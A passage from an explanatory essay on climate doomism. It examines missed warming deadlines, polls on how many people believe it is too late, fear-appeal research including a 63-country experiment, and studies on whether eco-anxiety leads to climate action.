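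In the short run, though, the deadline seems to have done what campaigners wanted. Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse randomly assigned more than 1,000 people to read an article that gave a deadline, an article that mentioned the deadline and refuted it, or nothing. The University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action* reports that people who read the deadline article saw climate change as more severe and supported political action more than those who read nothing. They also felt more able to do something about climate change, individually and together, and the researchers found no sign that anyone gave up.

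The refutation also strengthened people's belief that action works, but it did not raise support for political action above that of the third group, which read no article. Only a direct comparison could show whether the deadline article was more persuasive than the refutation. Because the third group read nothing, some of the benefit may have come simply from reading about the climate.

In more recent work, Ozlem Tetik and David Faro compared warnings that gave a date, such as "by 2046", with warnings that gave the time left, such as "within 20 years". King's College London's *Is that the time?* (2026) reports that the time-left wording made threats feel closer and increased support for action. In one test it drew 25% more engagement with an article, according to London Business School, and in another it made people more likely to donate to protect an endangered species. These results don't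 support Hayhoe's worry about complacency. However, all these experiments tested people's responses before the deadline, whereas Allen was asking about what happens when it arrives.

Four years before the 2030 deadline, the world is far from the cut the deadline was meant to bring about. Carbon Brief reports that greenhouse gas emissions have grown by an average of 0.8% a year since 2016 and were about the same in 2025 as in 2024. Even UNEP's lowest remaining scenario, which overshoots 1.5°C, requires a cut of 18% below 2025 levels by 2030, but current pledges would deliver 5 to 8%.

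### What scientists expected

In 2024 the Guardian asked 843 senior IPCC authors how much warming they expected by 2100, and about 380 replied. *'Impossible Not to Feel Hopeless'* (2024), published by Earth.Org, reports that 77% of respondents expected at least 2.5°C. Almost half expected at least 3°C, and only 6% thought the world would meet the 1.5°C limit, according to The Irish Times' *Global temperatures to rise at least 2.5 degrees this century* (2024). Five months later, UNEP still said that meeting the 1.5°C limit was technically possible.

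Both statements could be true, since one was about technical feasibility and the other about politics. But most people who hear an official say a goal is still possible will assume it has a reasonable chance of being met, when it may have very little. Health Policy Watch reports that the only pathway in UNEP's 2026 overshoot report that stayed within the remaining carbon budget required global carbon dioxide emissions to fall steadily from 2025 and reach zero by 2031.

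The survey has limits as a forecast. More than half of the scientists did not respond, and those who felt most strongly may have been the most likely to respond. Nearly three-quarters of respondents blamed a lack of political will for the world's slow progress, according to Common Dreams, but climate scientists have no special expertise in predicting politics. IPCC authors who doubted that warming would stay well below 2°C were, on the whole, more hopeful that the world would reach net zero carbon dioxide emissions in the second half of the century.

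Most of the scientists had not concluded that effort was pointless, either. EcoWatch reports that many told the Guardian they felt hopeless or frightened, but some also said the fight had to continue because each fraction of a degree of warming avoided means less suffering.

### When the worst case passed for the default

Other messages erred in the opposite direction. Through the 2010s many studies of climate damage used a scenario called RCP8.5, in which the world burns far more coal and warms by more than 4°C by 2100. Its designers meant it as a high-end case, but researchers and journalists often labelled it "business as usual", which made it sound like a forecast. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters wrote in Nature that colleagues should stop presenting it as the most likely outcome.

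Researchers have since dropped some of the worst-case scenarios. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, gives much of the credit to China's build-out of clean energy. If that is right, the scenarios became less plausible partly because people acted, so it would be unfair to dismiss them as false alarms. But calling an extreme case the default was a mistake from the start. Allen wrote in 2019 that people asked whether five degrees of warming kept him awake. He doubted the world would get that far and worried much more about the injustice and political breakdown that could come between two and three.

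Lower emissions make very high temperatures much less likely but do not rule them out, because the climate may be more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the central estimates assume. Someone who learned around 2015 that four or five degrees of warming was the expected outcome had a reason for despair that has since become much weaker, and may never have heard that the outlook changed.

### Why a threshold stops motivating once the world crosses it

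Each tonne of emissions that a campaign prevents reduces warming, even after the world passes 1.5°C. But someone who believes that passing 1.5°C brings catastrophe, and that little is lost otherwise, has good reason to campaign only while the outcome is still open. Once crossing is certain, no campaign can prevent it, and the same reasoning makes further effort look worthless. That person then becomes a doomer without changing any other belief.

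People who think of climate damage as increasing gradually never reach a point where it seems too late to act. But without a deadline, there is always a case for starting next year. Advocates who set a deadline probably create urgency that fades later.

The climate movement has lately been trying to replace the picture of 1.5°C as a cliff edge with the message that every fraction of a degree matters. *Notes from the other existential risk* recalls that the limit became a cliff edge "in a lot of people's heads", and that when 2024 came in above it, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost while "hastily rebuilding the narrative" around the new message. The science behind that message was not new. Hayhoe had summed up the 2018 report in almost the same words, "Every bit of warming matters", at the height of the twelve-year campaign. But people who first hear it after a target has failed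 may reasonably suspect that the standard for success has been changed to suit the result.

Some advocates now describe climate change both as a limit we must not cross and as a harm that grows with every fraction of a degree. Guterres (2026), in a video message to launch UNEP's overshoot report, began by saying that humanity was "speeding past the limit to avoid climate catastrophe". Taken literally, that means catastrophe is now unavoidable. He then said that more people will die with every fraction of a degree, which is a reason to keep going. The campaign network CAN Europe says the 1.5°C goal remains "because every fraction of a degree matters", but that is a reason to cut emissions at any temperature and doesn't make 1.5°C special. A better reason to keep the number is that governments agreed to it, so campaigners can hold them to it.

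### What the misses cost

There is little firm evidence on how missed targets have affected public trust. Asayama and colleagues warned of a crying-wolf effect but did not measure one, and 2030 has not arrived. Reactions to the UN's admission in September 2026 are mostly anecdotal. Killjoy came across some people who asked how the UN dared to give up, others who said nothing could be done, and others who were sure the plan to bring temperatures back down would work. Ross measured the share of doomers in Canada the year after 2024's record, but a single survey can't show whether that share had grown.

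Bill Hare, who runs the research institute Climate Analytics, feared that UNEP's overshoot report would become "a call to apathy rather than a call to arms". In Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), he accepted the report's admission of overshoot as correct but complained that it described the problem in detail and said too little about solutions, with only one passing reference to phasing out fossil fuels. Nobody has yet shown that readers reacted as he feared.

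The optimistic messages may have held back preparation for warming. *Notes from the other existential risk* reports that for years adaptation, meaning measures such as flood defences that limit the harm from warming, was "close to a dirty word" among climate campaigners because it sounded like defeat. Al Gore wrote in 1992 that believing we can adapt to almost anything is "a kind of laziness", but he had changed his mind by 2008. UNEP published its first full report on life above 1.5°C more than two years after the Guardian found that hardly any IPCC authors expected the limit to hold. Rich countries had other reasons for spending too little on adaptation, mainly money. But it is hard for officials to ask anyone to pay for the effects of passing a limit while insisting that it can still hold.

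## What believing or hearing that it is too late does to people

Estimates of how many people think it is too late vary widely, mainly because pollsters ask different questions. Ross's Canadian survey used the strictest definition. A few weeks later, Leger's *Attitudes towards Extreme Weather Events* (2025) asked 1,521 Canadians whether the consequences of climate change were still reversible. Ipsos' *Earth Day 2026* (2026), part of a 31-country polling project, reports how many people think the problem is already beyond control. Lakehead University's *Many young Canadians think Canada is doomed* describes a survey of a thousand Canadians aged 16 to 25 about the fate of humanity. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) asked 3,524 US adults whether countries would do enough.

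| Statement | Who was asked | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Climate action no longer matters (Ross) | Canadian adults | 11–12% |
| Climate change is already beyond control (Ipsos) | Adults in the Ipsos survey | 25% |
| It is too late to reverse the consequences (Leger) | Canadian adults | 38% |
| Humanity is doomed (Lakehead University) | Canadians aged 16–25 | 48% |
| Countries will not do enough to avoid the worst effects (Pew Research Center) | US adults | about 60% |

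Only the first statement amounts to doomism. A campaigner who knows that most coral reefs will probably die could tell Leger that it is too late to reverse the consequences and still lobby for lower emissions.

The wording may also explain part of the gap between the real share of doomers and the 42% that Ross's respondents guessed. Their guess was close to Leger's 38% if they were thinking of everyone who says it is too late in some general sense, but about 30 points off if they were using the strict definition. Social media could also have misled them, because doomers are more common among heavy users. Up to 37% of Bluesky users in Ross's survey called themselves doomers, though the survey can't show whether time online turns people into doomers or doomers spend more time online.

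Leger found almost no difference by age, although critics of doom talk often worry most about the young. Among Canadians under 35, 39% said it was too late, compared with 38% of those aged 55 and over. The figure was higher in Quebec, at 51%, but Quebecers still cared about the problem. They were more likely than people in any other province to say that the changing climate worried them (74%, against 63% nationally).

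### David Suzuki's "too late"

In July 2025 David Suzuki told the Canadian news site iPolitics, "I've never said this before to the media, but it's too late." Legree (2025), in *‘It’s too late’*, quotes him recalling a 1988 conference that ranked global warming second only to nuclear war as a threat to humanity. He said the world would have saved trillions of dollars and millions of lives if it had followed the conference's conclusions.

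CBC News reported within days that Suzuki had not entirely given up. He now wanted environmentalists to focus on community action and stop getting caught up in trying to force change through legal, political and economic systems (Stringer-Holden, 2025, *No, David Suzuki hasn't given up on the climate fight*). He had lost faith in one way of acting but still saw a point in acting. The first headline, however, was that the fight was lost. In *From frustration to action*, Greenpeace said it was in some ways a relief to hear someone of his stature speak so plainly, but feared that sounding so final would push other people into hopelessness and inaction.

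When Ross surveyed Canadians at the end of August, about 18% remembered the headline. Of those who had come across it, 54% had discussed it with people around them, most often with frustration, helplessness and anxiety. Greenpeace was therefore right about the feelings, but Ross did not measure whether anyone stopped taking action.

Leger asked its question both before and after the interview. The share of Canadians who said it was too late was 37% in June and 38% in September, a difference well within the margin of error, so the interview probably did little to inflate Ross's count of doomers. It could still have persuaded some people. If one in ten of those who remembered the headline had changed their minds, the national figure would have moved by less than two points, too little for a poll of this size to detect.

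### Expecting failure and calling action pointless

In 2022, 51% of US Democrats told Pew Research Center that the United States and other countries would not do enough to avoid the worst effects of climate change. By March 2026, 69% said so. In between, the Trump administration withdrew from international climate agreements and weakened limits on power plant emissions, so Democrats had good reason to lower their expectations.

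They still thought action could help. Among Democrats who thought climate change was doing the country at least some harm, 80% said the federal government could do a lot to reduce its effects. The two groups are so large that they must overlap, so many Democrats think the government could do a lot but expect that it won't. Respondents of both parties had much less faith in what ordinary Americans could do.

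Expecting governments to do too little is a prediction about their behaviour, not about what more effort would achieve. It can even strengthen the case for acting. If each extra tenth of a degree does more damage than the last, avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide prevents more damage in a hotter world. But expecting too little from others weakens the case for joining efforts that work only when enough people take part, such as a strike, because someone who expects a small turnout has a good reason to stay at home.

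In Ipsos' *People and Climate Change 2026* (2026), 52% of respondents disagreed that there is no point in changing our behaviour because it won't make any difference. Majorities in 28 of the 31 countries still thought individuals needed to do more. But fewer people than before thought that individuals who failed to act would be letting down future generations. Ipsos calls this "collective exhaustion", but people can tire of being asked to do something without concluding that it wouldn't work.

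### How frightening messages are supposed to work

In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte published a theory of frightening messages like Suzuki's, the extended parallel process model, to explain why the same message makes some people act and others look away.

Suppose a leaflet warns householders about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into cellars and can cause lung cancer. A reader first judges the threat, both how bad lung cancer would be and how likely it is that their own house has radon. If the threat seems minor or unlikely, the reader forgets the leaflet. If it seems serious and likely, the reader becomes frightened and then judges the remedy. Witte used the term "response efficacy" for the belief that a remedy works, in this case that ventilating a cellar removes the gas. Self-efficacy is the reader's belief that they could arrange and afford the ventilation.

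A frightened reader who answers yes to both questions starts ventilating the cellar, which Witte called danger control. A frightened reader who sees no workable remedy tries to reduce the fear instead, perhaps by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or deciding that the leaflet is scaremongering. Witte called this fear control. According to the model, a more frightening message helps when people believe in the remedy and backfires when they don't.

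By this theory, "it is too late" is about the worst message a campaigner could send, since it makes the threat seem as great as possible and denies that there is a remedy. The theory also supports Mann's advice to pair urgency with agency, but it fits climate change imperfectly. A householder who ventilates a cellar protects the people in that house, but nobody can protect their own home from climate change by cutting their own emissions. The remedy has to be collective, so a reader must believe that other people will act too. Doomers are also an odd case of fear control, because they don't deny the threat or avoid the subject. If doomism soothes them at all, it is presumably by relieving them of the duty to try.

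The evidence on fear messages only partly supports the model. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers, mostly about health, and found that frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the desired direction by an average *d* of 0.29. As Witte would expect, the messages worked better when they also told people what to do. But the researchers found no conditions under which they backfired, even when they offered no remedy.

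### The 63-country experiment

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tested a "doom and gloom" message against ten other ways of motivating people. They asked behavioural scientists for interventions and narrowed the 36 proposals to eleven. Between July 2022 and July 2023 they recruited people in 63 countries, mostly through online survey platforms, and randomly assigned each to one of the interventions or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

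The final sample was 59,440 people. It excluded about 24,000 others who finished the survey but failed an attention check or a practice task, so those who remained were probably more careful and patient than the general public.

| Intervention | What participants read or did |
|---|---|
| Negative emotion | Read about terrifying consequences of climate change; rated their feelings before and after |
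| Decreasing psychological distance | Read about recent disasters in their region; described how climate change would affect them |
| Letter to future generations | Wrote to a small child, who would read the letter as an adult, about their efforts for the planet |
| Future self-continuity | Read about the dangers of warming; wrote to themselves from the year 2030 |
| Effective collective action | Read about successes such as the repair of the ozone layer, and protests that changed policy |
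| Working-together norms | Read a flier inviting them to join in with others; answered 15 questions about it |
| Dynamic social norms | Read that more and more people are worried and taking action |
| Correcting pluralistic ignorance | Guessed how many compatriots call climate change an emergency; saw the real figure |
| Scientific consensus | Read that 99% of expert climate scientists agree that humans are the main cause |
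| Binding moral foundations | Read a patriotic appeal for clean energy, beside a picture of the national flag |
| System justification | Read that climate change threatens their national way of life |

The text meant to cause negative emotion began with the claim that climate change was happening much faster than scientists had thought. It told readers worried about polar bears, glaciers and rising seas that "you are barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". That phrase, and much of the passage around it, comes almost word for word from the opening of "The Uninhabitable Earth", the 2017 Wallace-Wells essay that started the argument over doom. The experiment therefore tested writing very close to what critics had warned about. But the quoted passage describes how bad climate change could get and doesn't claim that it is too late to prevent this.

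After reading, participants rated how strongly they believed that climate change was a serious, man-made emergency and how strongly they supported nine policies, such as carbon taxes and better public transport. They also said whether they would share a climate message on social media. Finally, they could do a dull task to get real trees planted. Each page showed 60 numbers, and participants had to pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree for each page finished, up to eight.

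The effects on belief and policy support were small. Decreasing psychological distance raised belief the most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, and writing to a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. Belief already averaged about 86 out of 100, so it had little room to rise. None of the eleven interventions lowered either measure on average, but the negative text appeared to reduce policy support among people who started with low or moderate belief in climate change. This looks like the rejection Witte's model predicts, but those people are not the would-be campaigners Mann fears losing.

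The negative text increased willingness to share more than anything else tested, by 12.1% compared with the control group (plausible range 9.8 to 14.6%). It had this effect even on sceptics. Among tweets by 50 environmental activists between 2015 and 2020, the more negative ones also spread further. If gloomy posts spread the furthest, they may help explain why people overestimate the number of doomers.

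The post that participants were asked to share said that giving up meat and dairy for two meals out of three could cut food-related emissions by 60%, and called this "an easy way" to fight climate change. It therefore offered frightened readers a simple remedy straight away, which is when fear should work according to Witte's model. The result doesn't show that people would have been as keen to share a post that offered them nothing to do.

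### Why people planted fewer trees

No intervention made people plant more trees than the control group, and about half of the interventions, including the negative text, led people to plant fewer. The negative text's result is the closest the experiment came to showing that gloomy messages make people give up. Vlasceanu and colleagues mention that someone who has just read about enormous disasters may feel that planting a few trees is futile.

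Tiredness probably explains the drop in tree planting better than a sense of futility does. The interventions that reduced planting took the longest, and people who have spent several minutes writing a letter have less patience left for sorting numbers. Futility would explain why the negative text reduced planting, but the working-together flier and the letter to future generations reduced it too, and neither dwells on disaster.

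When the researchers adjusted for the time each intervention took, five interventions increased tree planting, though some of the negative effects remained. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. It also loses some of the benefit of random assignment, because people who choose to spend longer on a text may differ from those who rush.

Another experiment helps to separate the role of effort from that of time. Participants could make a physical effort to raise money for a climate charity or a hunger charity, after receiving one of eleven interventions or none. University of Birmingham's *Tie climate action to protecting a way of life to increase motivation* reports that one of the most successful interventions was decreasing psychological distance, which describes nearby disasters and asks people to imagine how they will suffer. The same intervention had reduced tree planting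 in the 63-country experiment, but vivid bad news evidently doesn't stop people from making an effort in general.

The tree task also casts doubt on one remedy for doomism. *I have no future* recommends telling people how many others support climate action. The intervention that corrected pluralistic ignorance did almost exactly that. It had no effect on belief, policy support or sharing, and it slightly reduced tree planting before the adjustment for time. However, it corrected people's view of how many others were worried, and telling them that few others have given up might work better.

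### How far the experiment reaches

The experiment is strong evidence that reading one alarming text does not make ordinary people stop supporting climate policy. It is weaker evidence about the effects of doomism, because no group read that catastrophe was now unavoidable. It also did not test Witte's model directly, which would require giving some people both a frightening text and a hopeful one, and others only one of the two.

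Participants also read their text once and answered within minutes. Someone who reads such messages every night for a year might react differently, either getting used to them or slowly losing heart. Supporting a carbon tax in a survey requires no sacrifice, and the tree task, the most demanding of the four outcomes, took only a few minutes of boring work. Vlasceanu and colleagues call for research on activism and civic participation.

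The most important gap concerns the committed people whom Mann fears losing. Most participants believed in climate change, but that doesn't mean they campaigned on it. If 2% of a sample were active campaigners and a text made a quarter of them quit, it would be a disaster for the movement. But only one participant in 200 would have quit, so the average for the whole sample would barely change.

Experts' intuitions are a poor substitute for such evidence. In a linked study, academics and members of the public predicted how the interventions would affect Americans. The academics were more accurate about belief and policy support, but on tree planting neither group was more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no effect.

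### Fear and dread

Some researchers think the intensity of fear decides whether it helps. In Britain, 418 people who took part in the 63-country project also rated how strongly they felt ten emotions at that moment. In an analysis published in 2026, researchers found that, after allowing for the other nine emotions, people who felt more fear supported climate policy more, and those who felt more dread supported it less. Support was 0.20 standard deviations higher for each additional standard deviation of fear, and 0.24 lower for each additional standard deviation of dread. The researchers suggest that dread may be a fear so strong that it overwhelms people, as Witte's model would allow.

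That conclusion rests on weak evidence. The emotions, together with gender, accounted for only about 5% of the differences in policy support. Fear and dread are so closely related that a few unusual answers can push their estimated effects in opposite directions when both are in the same statistical model. The researchers also tested ten emotions against three outcomes, and one or two of those thirty tests would be expected to pass the usual threshold by chance.

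Timing is also a problem, because participants rated their emotions at the end of the survey, after reading an intervention and answering the policy questions. They were asked how they felt in general, so someone who reported dread may have been worried about something other than climate change. Helplessness, which critics of doomism might expect to matter most, predicted neither policy support nor tree planting. It is plausible that fear helps until it turns into dread, but testing this would require an experiment that produces each feeling separately.

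### Being told that failure is natural

Many writers explain climate inaction by saying that evolution has left humans unable to respond to distant, abstract threats. *Challenging the Idea That Humans Are Not Designed to Solve Climate Change*, a critique in a psychology journal, objects that this explanation plays down how much people and populations differ and oversimplifies the research. The explanation could also do harm, because people who believe that human nature makes failure certain may see no point in trying and so bring about the failure they expect.

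*Wired to fail?* (2026) describes a planned test of that fear. The researchers would randomly assign people to read that inaction is rooted in human psychology, to read about successful climate campaigns, or to read something unrelated, then measure their fatalism about the climate, belief in collective efficacy, support for policies and intentions to act. Unlike the text adapted from Wallace-Wells, the first text challenges the belief that action can work, and losing that belief is what turns pessimism into doomism. The abstract, for a conference in August 2026, gives no results. Measuring intentions right after reading would not answer Mann's question anyway, because that would require following campaigners for months or years to see who drops out.

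## Whether eco-anxiety leads to action

Experiments can show how a frightening text affects people within minutes, but some people feel distressed about the environment for years. Psychologists call this eco-anxiety, or climate anxiety when it concerns climate change. Campaigners often hope that anxious people will act, and therapists often recommend action as a treatment. McLean (2024) points out in the thesis *Do Climate Anxiety and Pro-Environmental Behaviour Affect One Another?* that if both are right, the result is a virtuous circle in which anxiety leads people to help the planet and helping calms them down.

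### Worry, anxiety and impairment

Worry about the climate becomes anxiety when it persists and brings bodily tension, such as a racing heart, according to *Anxiety and Worry about Six Categories of Climate Change Impacts*. These feelings cause impairment when they interfere with ordinary life, for example by keeping someone awake. Climate anxiety is not a mental disorder, though *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* considers it clinically significant when the emotions become hard to control. In *What is ‘climate anxiety’?* (Dunne, 2025), the Leipzig psychologist Clara Kühner calls it "a normal healthy reaction to an actual threat", but adds that people need support if it disturbs their sleep or daily functioning.

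The questionnaire that researchers use most, the Climate Change Anxiety Scale, mainly measures impairment. Respondents say how often each statement applies to them, from 1 ("never") to 5 ("almost always"). Wolstenholme, Steentjes and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action*, used a six-item version that includes these statements:

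- "Thinking about climate change makes it difficult for me to sleep"
- "My concerns about climate change undermine my ability to work to my potential"

The other four are about difficulty concentrating, difficulty having fun with family or friends, difficulty finishing work on time, and wondering why one can't handle climate change better. Someone can be extremely worried about the climate and still answer "never" to all six.

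Most people score low on measures of climate anxiety. Wolstenholme and colleagues surveyed 2,087 British adults in 2022 and 2023 and put 37% in a group with no climate anxiety, 49% in a mild group and 14% in a high group. But the high group included anyone whose average answer was above "rarely", such as a person who answered "rarely" to five statements and one step higher to the sixth.

Rana, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the relationship of eco-emotions*, found no validated thresholds for calling a score low, moderate or high, so any figure for how many people "have" climate anxiety depends on the cutoff researchers choose. It also depends on whom they survey. *Climate worry*, a study of more than 1,200 Swedish adults, sought out people who worry about the climate. Oxford's Environmental Change Institute announced that nearly 40% of them were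 highly worried and that a third were significantly impaired.

### The survey of 10,000 young people

In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, 1,000 from each of ten countries. *International Conference on Population and Development (ICPD) Programme of Action* lists the countries as Australia, Brazil, Finland, France, India, Nigeria, the Philippines, Portugal, the UK and the US. According to *Hope and Fear*, 59% of respondents were very or extremely worried about climate change, 75% found the future frightening and 45% said their feelings about the climate harmed their daily lives. *How children make sense of climate change* reports that 56% believed that "humanity is doomed".

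The last figure shows that a very dark view of the future is common among young people, and not only in rich countries. It doesn't show that most of them are doomers. People can agree that humanity is doomed without specifying when, how likely it is, or whether action could still make the outcome less bad. One person may take "doomed" to mean extinction, and another may take it to mean a harder life for their grandchildren.

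Another answer suggests that many respondents did not expect the end soon. Only 39% said climate change made them hesitant to have children, so at least 17% of the whole sample called humanity doomed without reporting that hesitation. Some of those people may not have wanted children anyway, but that is unlikely to be true of all of them.

The 56% is also an average of ten samples of equal size, so Portugal counts as much as India and the figure is not an estimate for the world's young people. Differences in the questions may explain why 45% reported harm to their daily lives while scores on the anxiety scale were low. Someone who lost sleep during one bad wildfire season can truthfully say that the climate has affected their life and still answer "rarely" to every statement on the scale.

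### How closely anxiety goes with action

In 2025 Kühner and colleagues pooled 94 studies of about 170,000 adults in 27 countries. Dunne reports that people with more climate anxiety had poorer wellbeing, but were also more likely to save energy, take part in activism and support climate policies. These links held after the researchers accounted for general anxiety, so climate anxiety is more than a general tendency to be anxious. More than half of the studies came from Europe, and only one each from Africa and South America.

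*How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* (2026) pools 20 studies and finds an average correlation of 0.24 between eco-anxiety and action. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 58% of people with above-average anxiety would also be more active than average. The paper reports 34,206 participants, but this probably counts some people more than once, because 20 studies with a median of 476 participants and a maximum of 2,080 can't add up to more than about 25,600.

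The 95% confidence interval for that average, 0.15 to 0.32, shows how precisely the researchers know it. The 95% prediction interval, −0.22 to 0.61, shows where the true correlation would probably lie in a new, similar study. In the same way, a meteorologist can know a city's average July temperature to within a fraction of a degree and still be unsure about next Tuesday's temperature.

Suppose a climate group wants to know whether its more anxious members are also more active. Going by the average correlation, 58% of the more anxious half would be more active than average. But the prediction interval runs from 43%, which would mean that anxious members do less than the others, to 71%. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, about one in six is negative. Half of the variation arose within studies, for instance between types of behaviour, so the answer also depends on what the group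 counts as action. The group would learn more by asking its own members than by relying on the average.

Eco-anxiety is more consistently associated with poor mental health than with action. *A meta-analysis on the relationship between climate anxiety and wellbeing* (Gago, Sargisson and Milfont, 2024) pooled studies that used the Climate Change Anxiety Scale. Rana and colleagues reviewed research on anger, fear, guilt, hope and other "eco-emotions" among people aged 18 to 29, but only eco-anxiety had enough comparable studies to pool.

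| What eco-anxiety was compared with | Source | Studies | Average *r* | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-environmental action | *How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* | 20 | 0.24 | −0.22 to 0.61 |
| Wellbeing | Gago and colleagues | 25 | −0.30 | – |
| Depression | Rana and colleagues | 21 | 0.29 | −0.06 to 0.57 |
| General anxiety | Rana and colleagues | 33 | 0.34 | 0.06 to 0.57 |
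| Stress | Rana and colleagues | 10 | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.55 |

For general anxiety and stress, the whole prediction interval lies above zero, so a new study of similar people would very probably also find a positive link with climate anxiety. Some of the link, however, arises because the questionnaires count the same symptoms. Depressed people often sleep badly and struggle to concentrate, and the climate scale counts both as signs of climate anxiety if people blame climate change for them.

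Gago and colleagues also found that the link between eco-anxiety and poor wellbeing was stronger in samples that identified more closely with the environment, which suggests that committed campaigners may be more affected. Concern about the climate may not cause much of this distress, though. Mcbride, Hammond and colleagues (2021) followed 13,453 New Zealanders and found that such concern predicted only slightly more psychological distress a year later and did not predict a change in life satisfaction.

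### Does anxiety come first?

The correlation between anxiety and action could arise because anxiety pushes people to act, because campaigning makes them anxious, or because people who care deeply about the environment both worry more and do more. Of the 60 results in the 2026 meta-analysis, 53 came from studies that measured anxiety and action at the same time, so they don't show which of these explanations are correct.

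Wolstenholme and colleagues tried to separate anxiety from concern, which they measured by asking how worried people were and how serious and urgent they thought climate change was. Among equally concerned people, those with high anxiety rated their likelihood of climate activism 1.23 points higher on a five-point scale than those with none. That counts against the idea that concern alone explains the link between anxiety and activism. But respondents answered all the questions in one sitting and said what they were likely to do over the next year, not what they had done, so anxious people may intend to do more without actually doing more.

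Studies that follow the same people over time can compare each person's anxiety and action with their own usual levels. Suppose Maria is more anxious than usual in March. If anxiety causes action, she should do more than usual in April. Her lifelong love of nature can't explain the increase, because it didn't change, but a heatwave could if it both alarmed her and started a local campaign.

McLean applied this method to five monthly surveys of 700 adults in Australia and New Zealand. People who were more anxious than usual one month did not take detectably more action the next, and people who took more action than usual did not become detectably less anxious. Anxiety was very low throughout, so the study provides little evidence about severe anxiety, and the monthly surveys could miss an effect that takes a year to build up.

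Salla Veijonaho followed Finnish adolescents for up to three years, in sub-studies of 650 to 3,000 participants each. Adolescents with more climate distress generally did more for the environment. Yet when they were more distressed than usual, they reported doing less than usual a year later, and when they did more than usual, they later became more distressed, according to the University of Helsinki's *Broadest study to date on climate change distress among Finnish adolescents*. Veijonaho suggests that a sudden rise in distress can overwhelm young people, and that those who act alone may take too much responsibility for a problem no individual can solve.

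These findings are compatible. Distressed adolescents can be more active than their classmates even if a rise in distress makes each of them less active. Similarly, skilled typists are faster and more accurate than beginners, but any typist who speeds up makes more mistakes. Veijonaho also found an exception. Among adolescents who were hopeful and trusted society, a rise in distress went with more action, and more action did not bring more distress.

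Some of the longitudinal evidence is less discouraging. *How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* cites a 2023 study by Pavani and colleagues in which anxiety predicted slightly more action later. Still, the studies that compare the same people at different times make it likely that much of the overall correlation comes from lasting differences between people, such as how much they care about the environment. If so, a campaign that made its audience more anxious would increase action much less than the figure of 0.24 suggests.

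Some researchers suspect that moderate anxiety motivates people and severe anxiety paralyses them. Wolstenholme and colleagues found no sign of this, as people in the high-anxiety group were the most willing to act. But that group included even people whose answers averaged just above "rarely", so it probably contained few people with severe anxiety.

Randomly assigning people to different levels of anxiety would be a much better test of whether anxiety causes action, but no ethics committee would let researchers keep volunteers anxious for a year.

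### Does acting make people less anxious?

A study of more than 5,000 Finnish adults gives some support to the claim that action cures anxiety. Veera Nieminen and colleagues found that those who worried about the climate had more symptoms of depression and anxiety. These symptoms were less common among people who combined hope about the climate with action, such as volunteering, eating a plant-based diet or not flying, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *Climate-related depressive symptoms may be alleviated through action and hope*.

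The study found an association, so "alleviated" in that title overstates the result. Depressed people often lack the energy to volunteer and find it hard to hope, which would produce the same result even if action did nothing for mental health. The benefit was also linked to hope and action together, so the finding doesn't support prescribing action to someone who has no hope.

Many activists would say that acting with others helps with climate distress, but the evidence is mixed. According to *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents*, a survey by Schwartz and colleagues found that climate anxiety was less closely tied to depressive symptoms among people who took collective action, while individual action made no such difference. But *The relationships among nature connectedness, climate anxiety, climate action, climate knowledge* reports less distress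 among people who took individual action and more among those who took collective action.

*Hope, Coping and Eco-Anxiety* asked young Australians how they felt when they took part in climate action. They felt more optimistic, with an average of 6.25 on a scale where 5 was neutral, but hardly any calmer, at 5.16. Members of environmental groups felt the most optimistic. These results plausibly reflect how action affects people, though they rely on participants' own accounts of why they felt as they did.

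The most detailed evidence comes from Thompson, Curtin and colleagues (2026), in *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action*. They surveyed 241 people in the UK aged 16 to 35, including 151 environmental activists or volunteers, and repeated the survey after six and twelve months. At the start, the activists and volunteers had higher wellbeing than the others but also more climate distress and impairment.

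Six months later, the activists and volunteers had gained in wellbeing, hope and sense of connection to other people, compared with the control group. Their general psychological distress had fallen, but their climate distress had risen. By twelve months, their climate distress and impairment combined had dropped below the starting level relative to the control group, and they still had an advantage in wellbeing. One activist said that dread and anxiety start to fade a little as people get more involved and a sense of community replaces them.

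The study supports a modest version of the activists' claim, that people can feel better in general while feeling worse about the climate, and that the climate distress may later ease. But everyone in the active group was already active when the study began, so it doesn't show what happens when somebody becomes active. At six months the active group scored 5.6 points higher than controls on a wellbeing scale from 7 to 35, although both groups had begun the study with the same score. That is a surprisingly large difference between people who had not changed what they were doing.

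Dropout may explain part of the result. Only 53% of participants completed the final survey, and if burnt-out activists were the most likely to leave, those who remained would look healthier than activists as a whole. The researchers gave extra weight to participants who resembled those who left, but could match them only on what they had measured at the start. The timing of the six-month survey may also explain the rise in distress. It took place in the summer of 2024, in what was then the hottest year on record, when British courts were giving activists long prison sentences.

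Thompson and colleagues also tested whether connection and hope explained the fall in climate distress, and found that they did not. Activists who gained more of either tended to have more climate distress later, although those who felt more connected had higher wellbeing. Friends in a movement may therefore improve activists' wellbeing without reducing their distress about the climate.

### Private behaviour, protest and anger

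*How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* finds that eco-anxiety correlates more strongly with public action, such as activism and advocacy (0.36), than with private behaviour, such as turning down the heating (0.22). The researchers conclude that therapists and educators should steer anxious people towards collective action.

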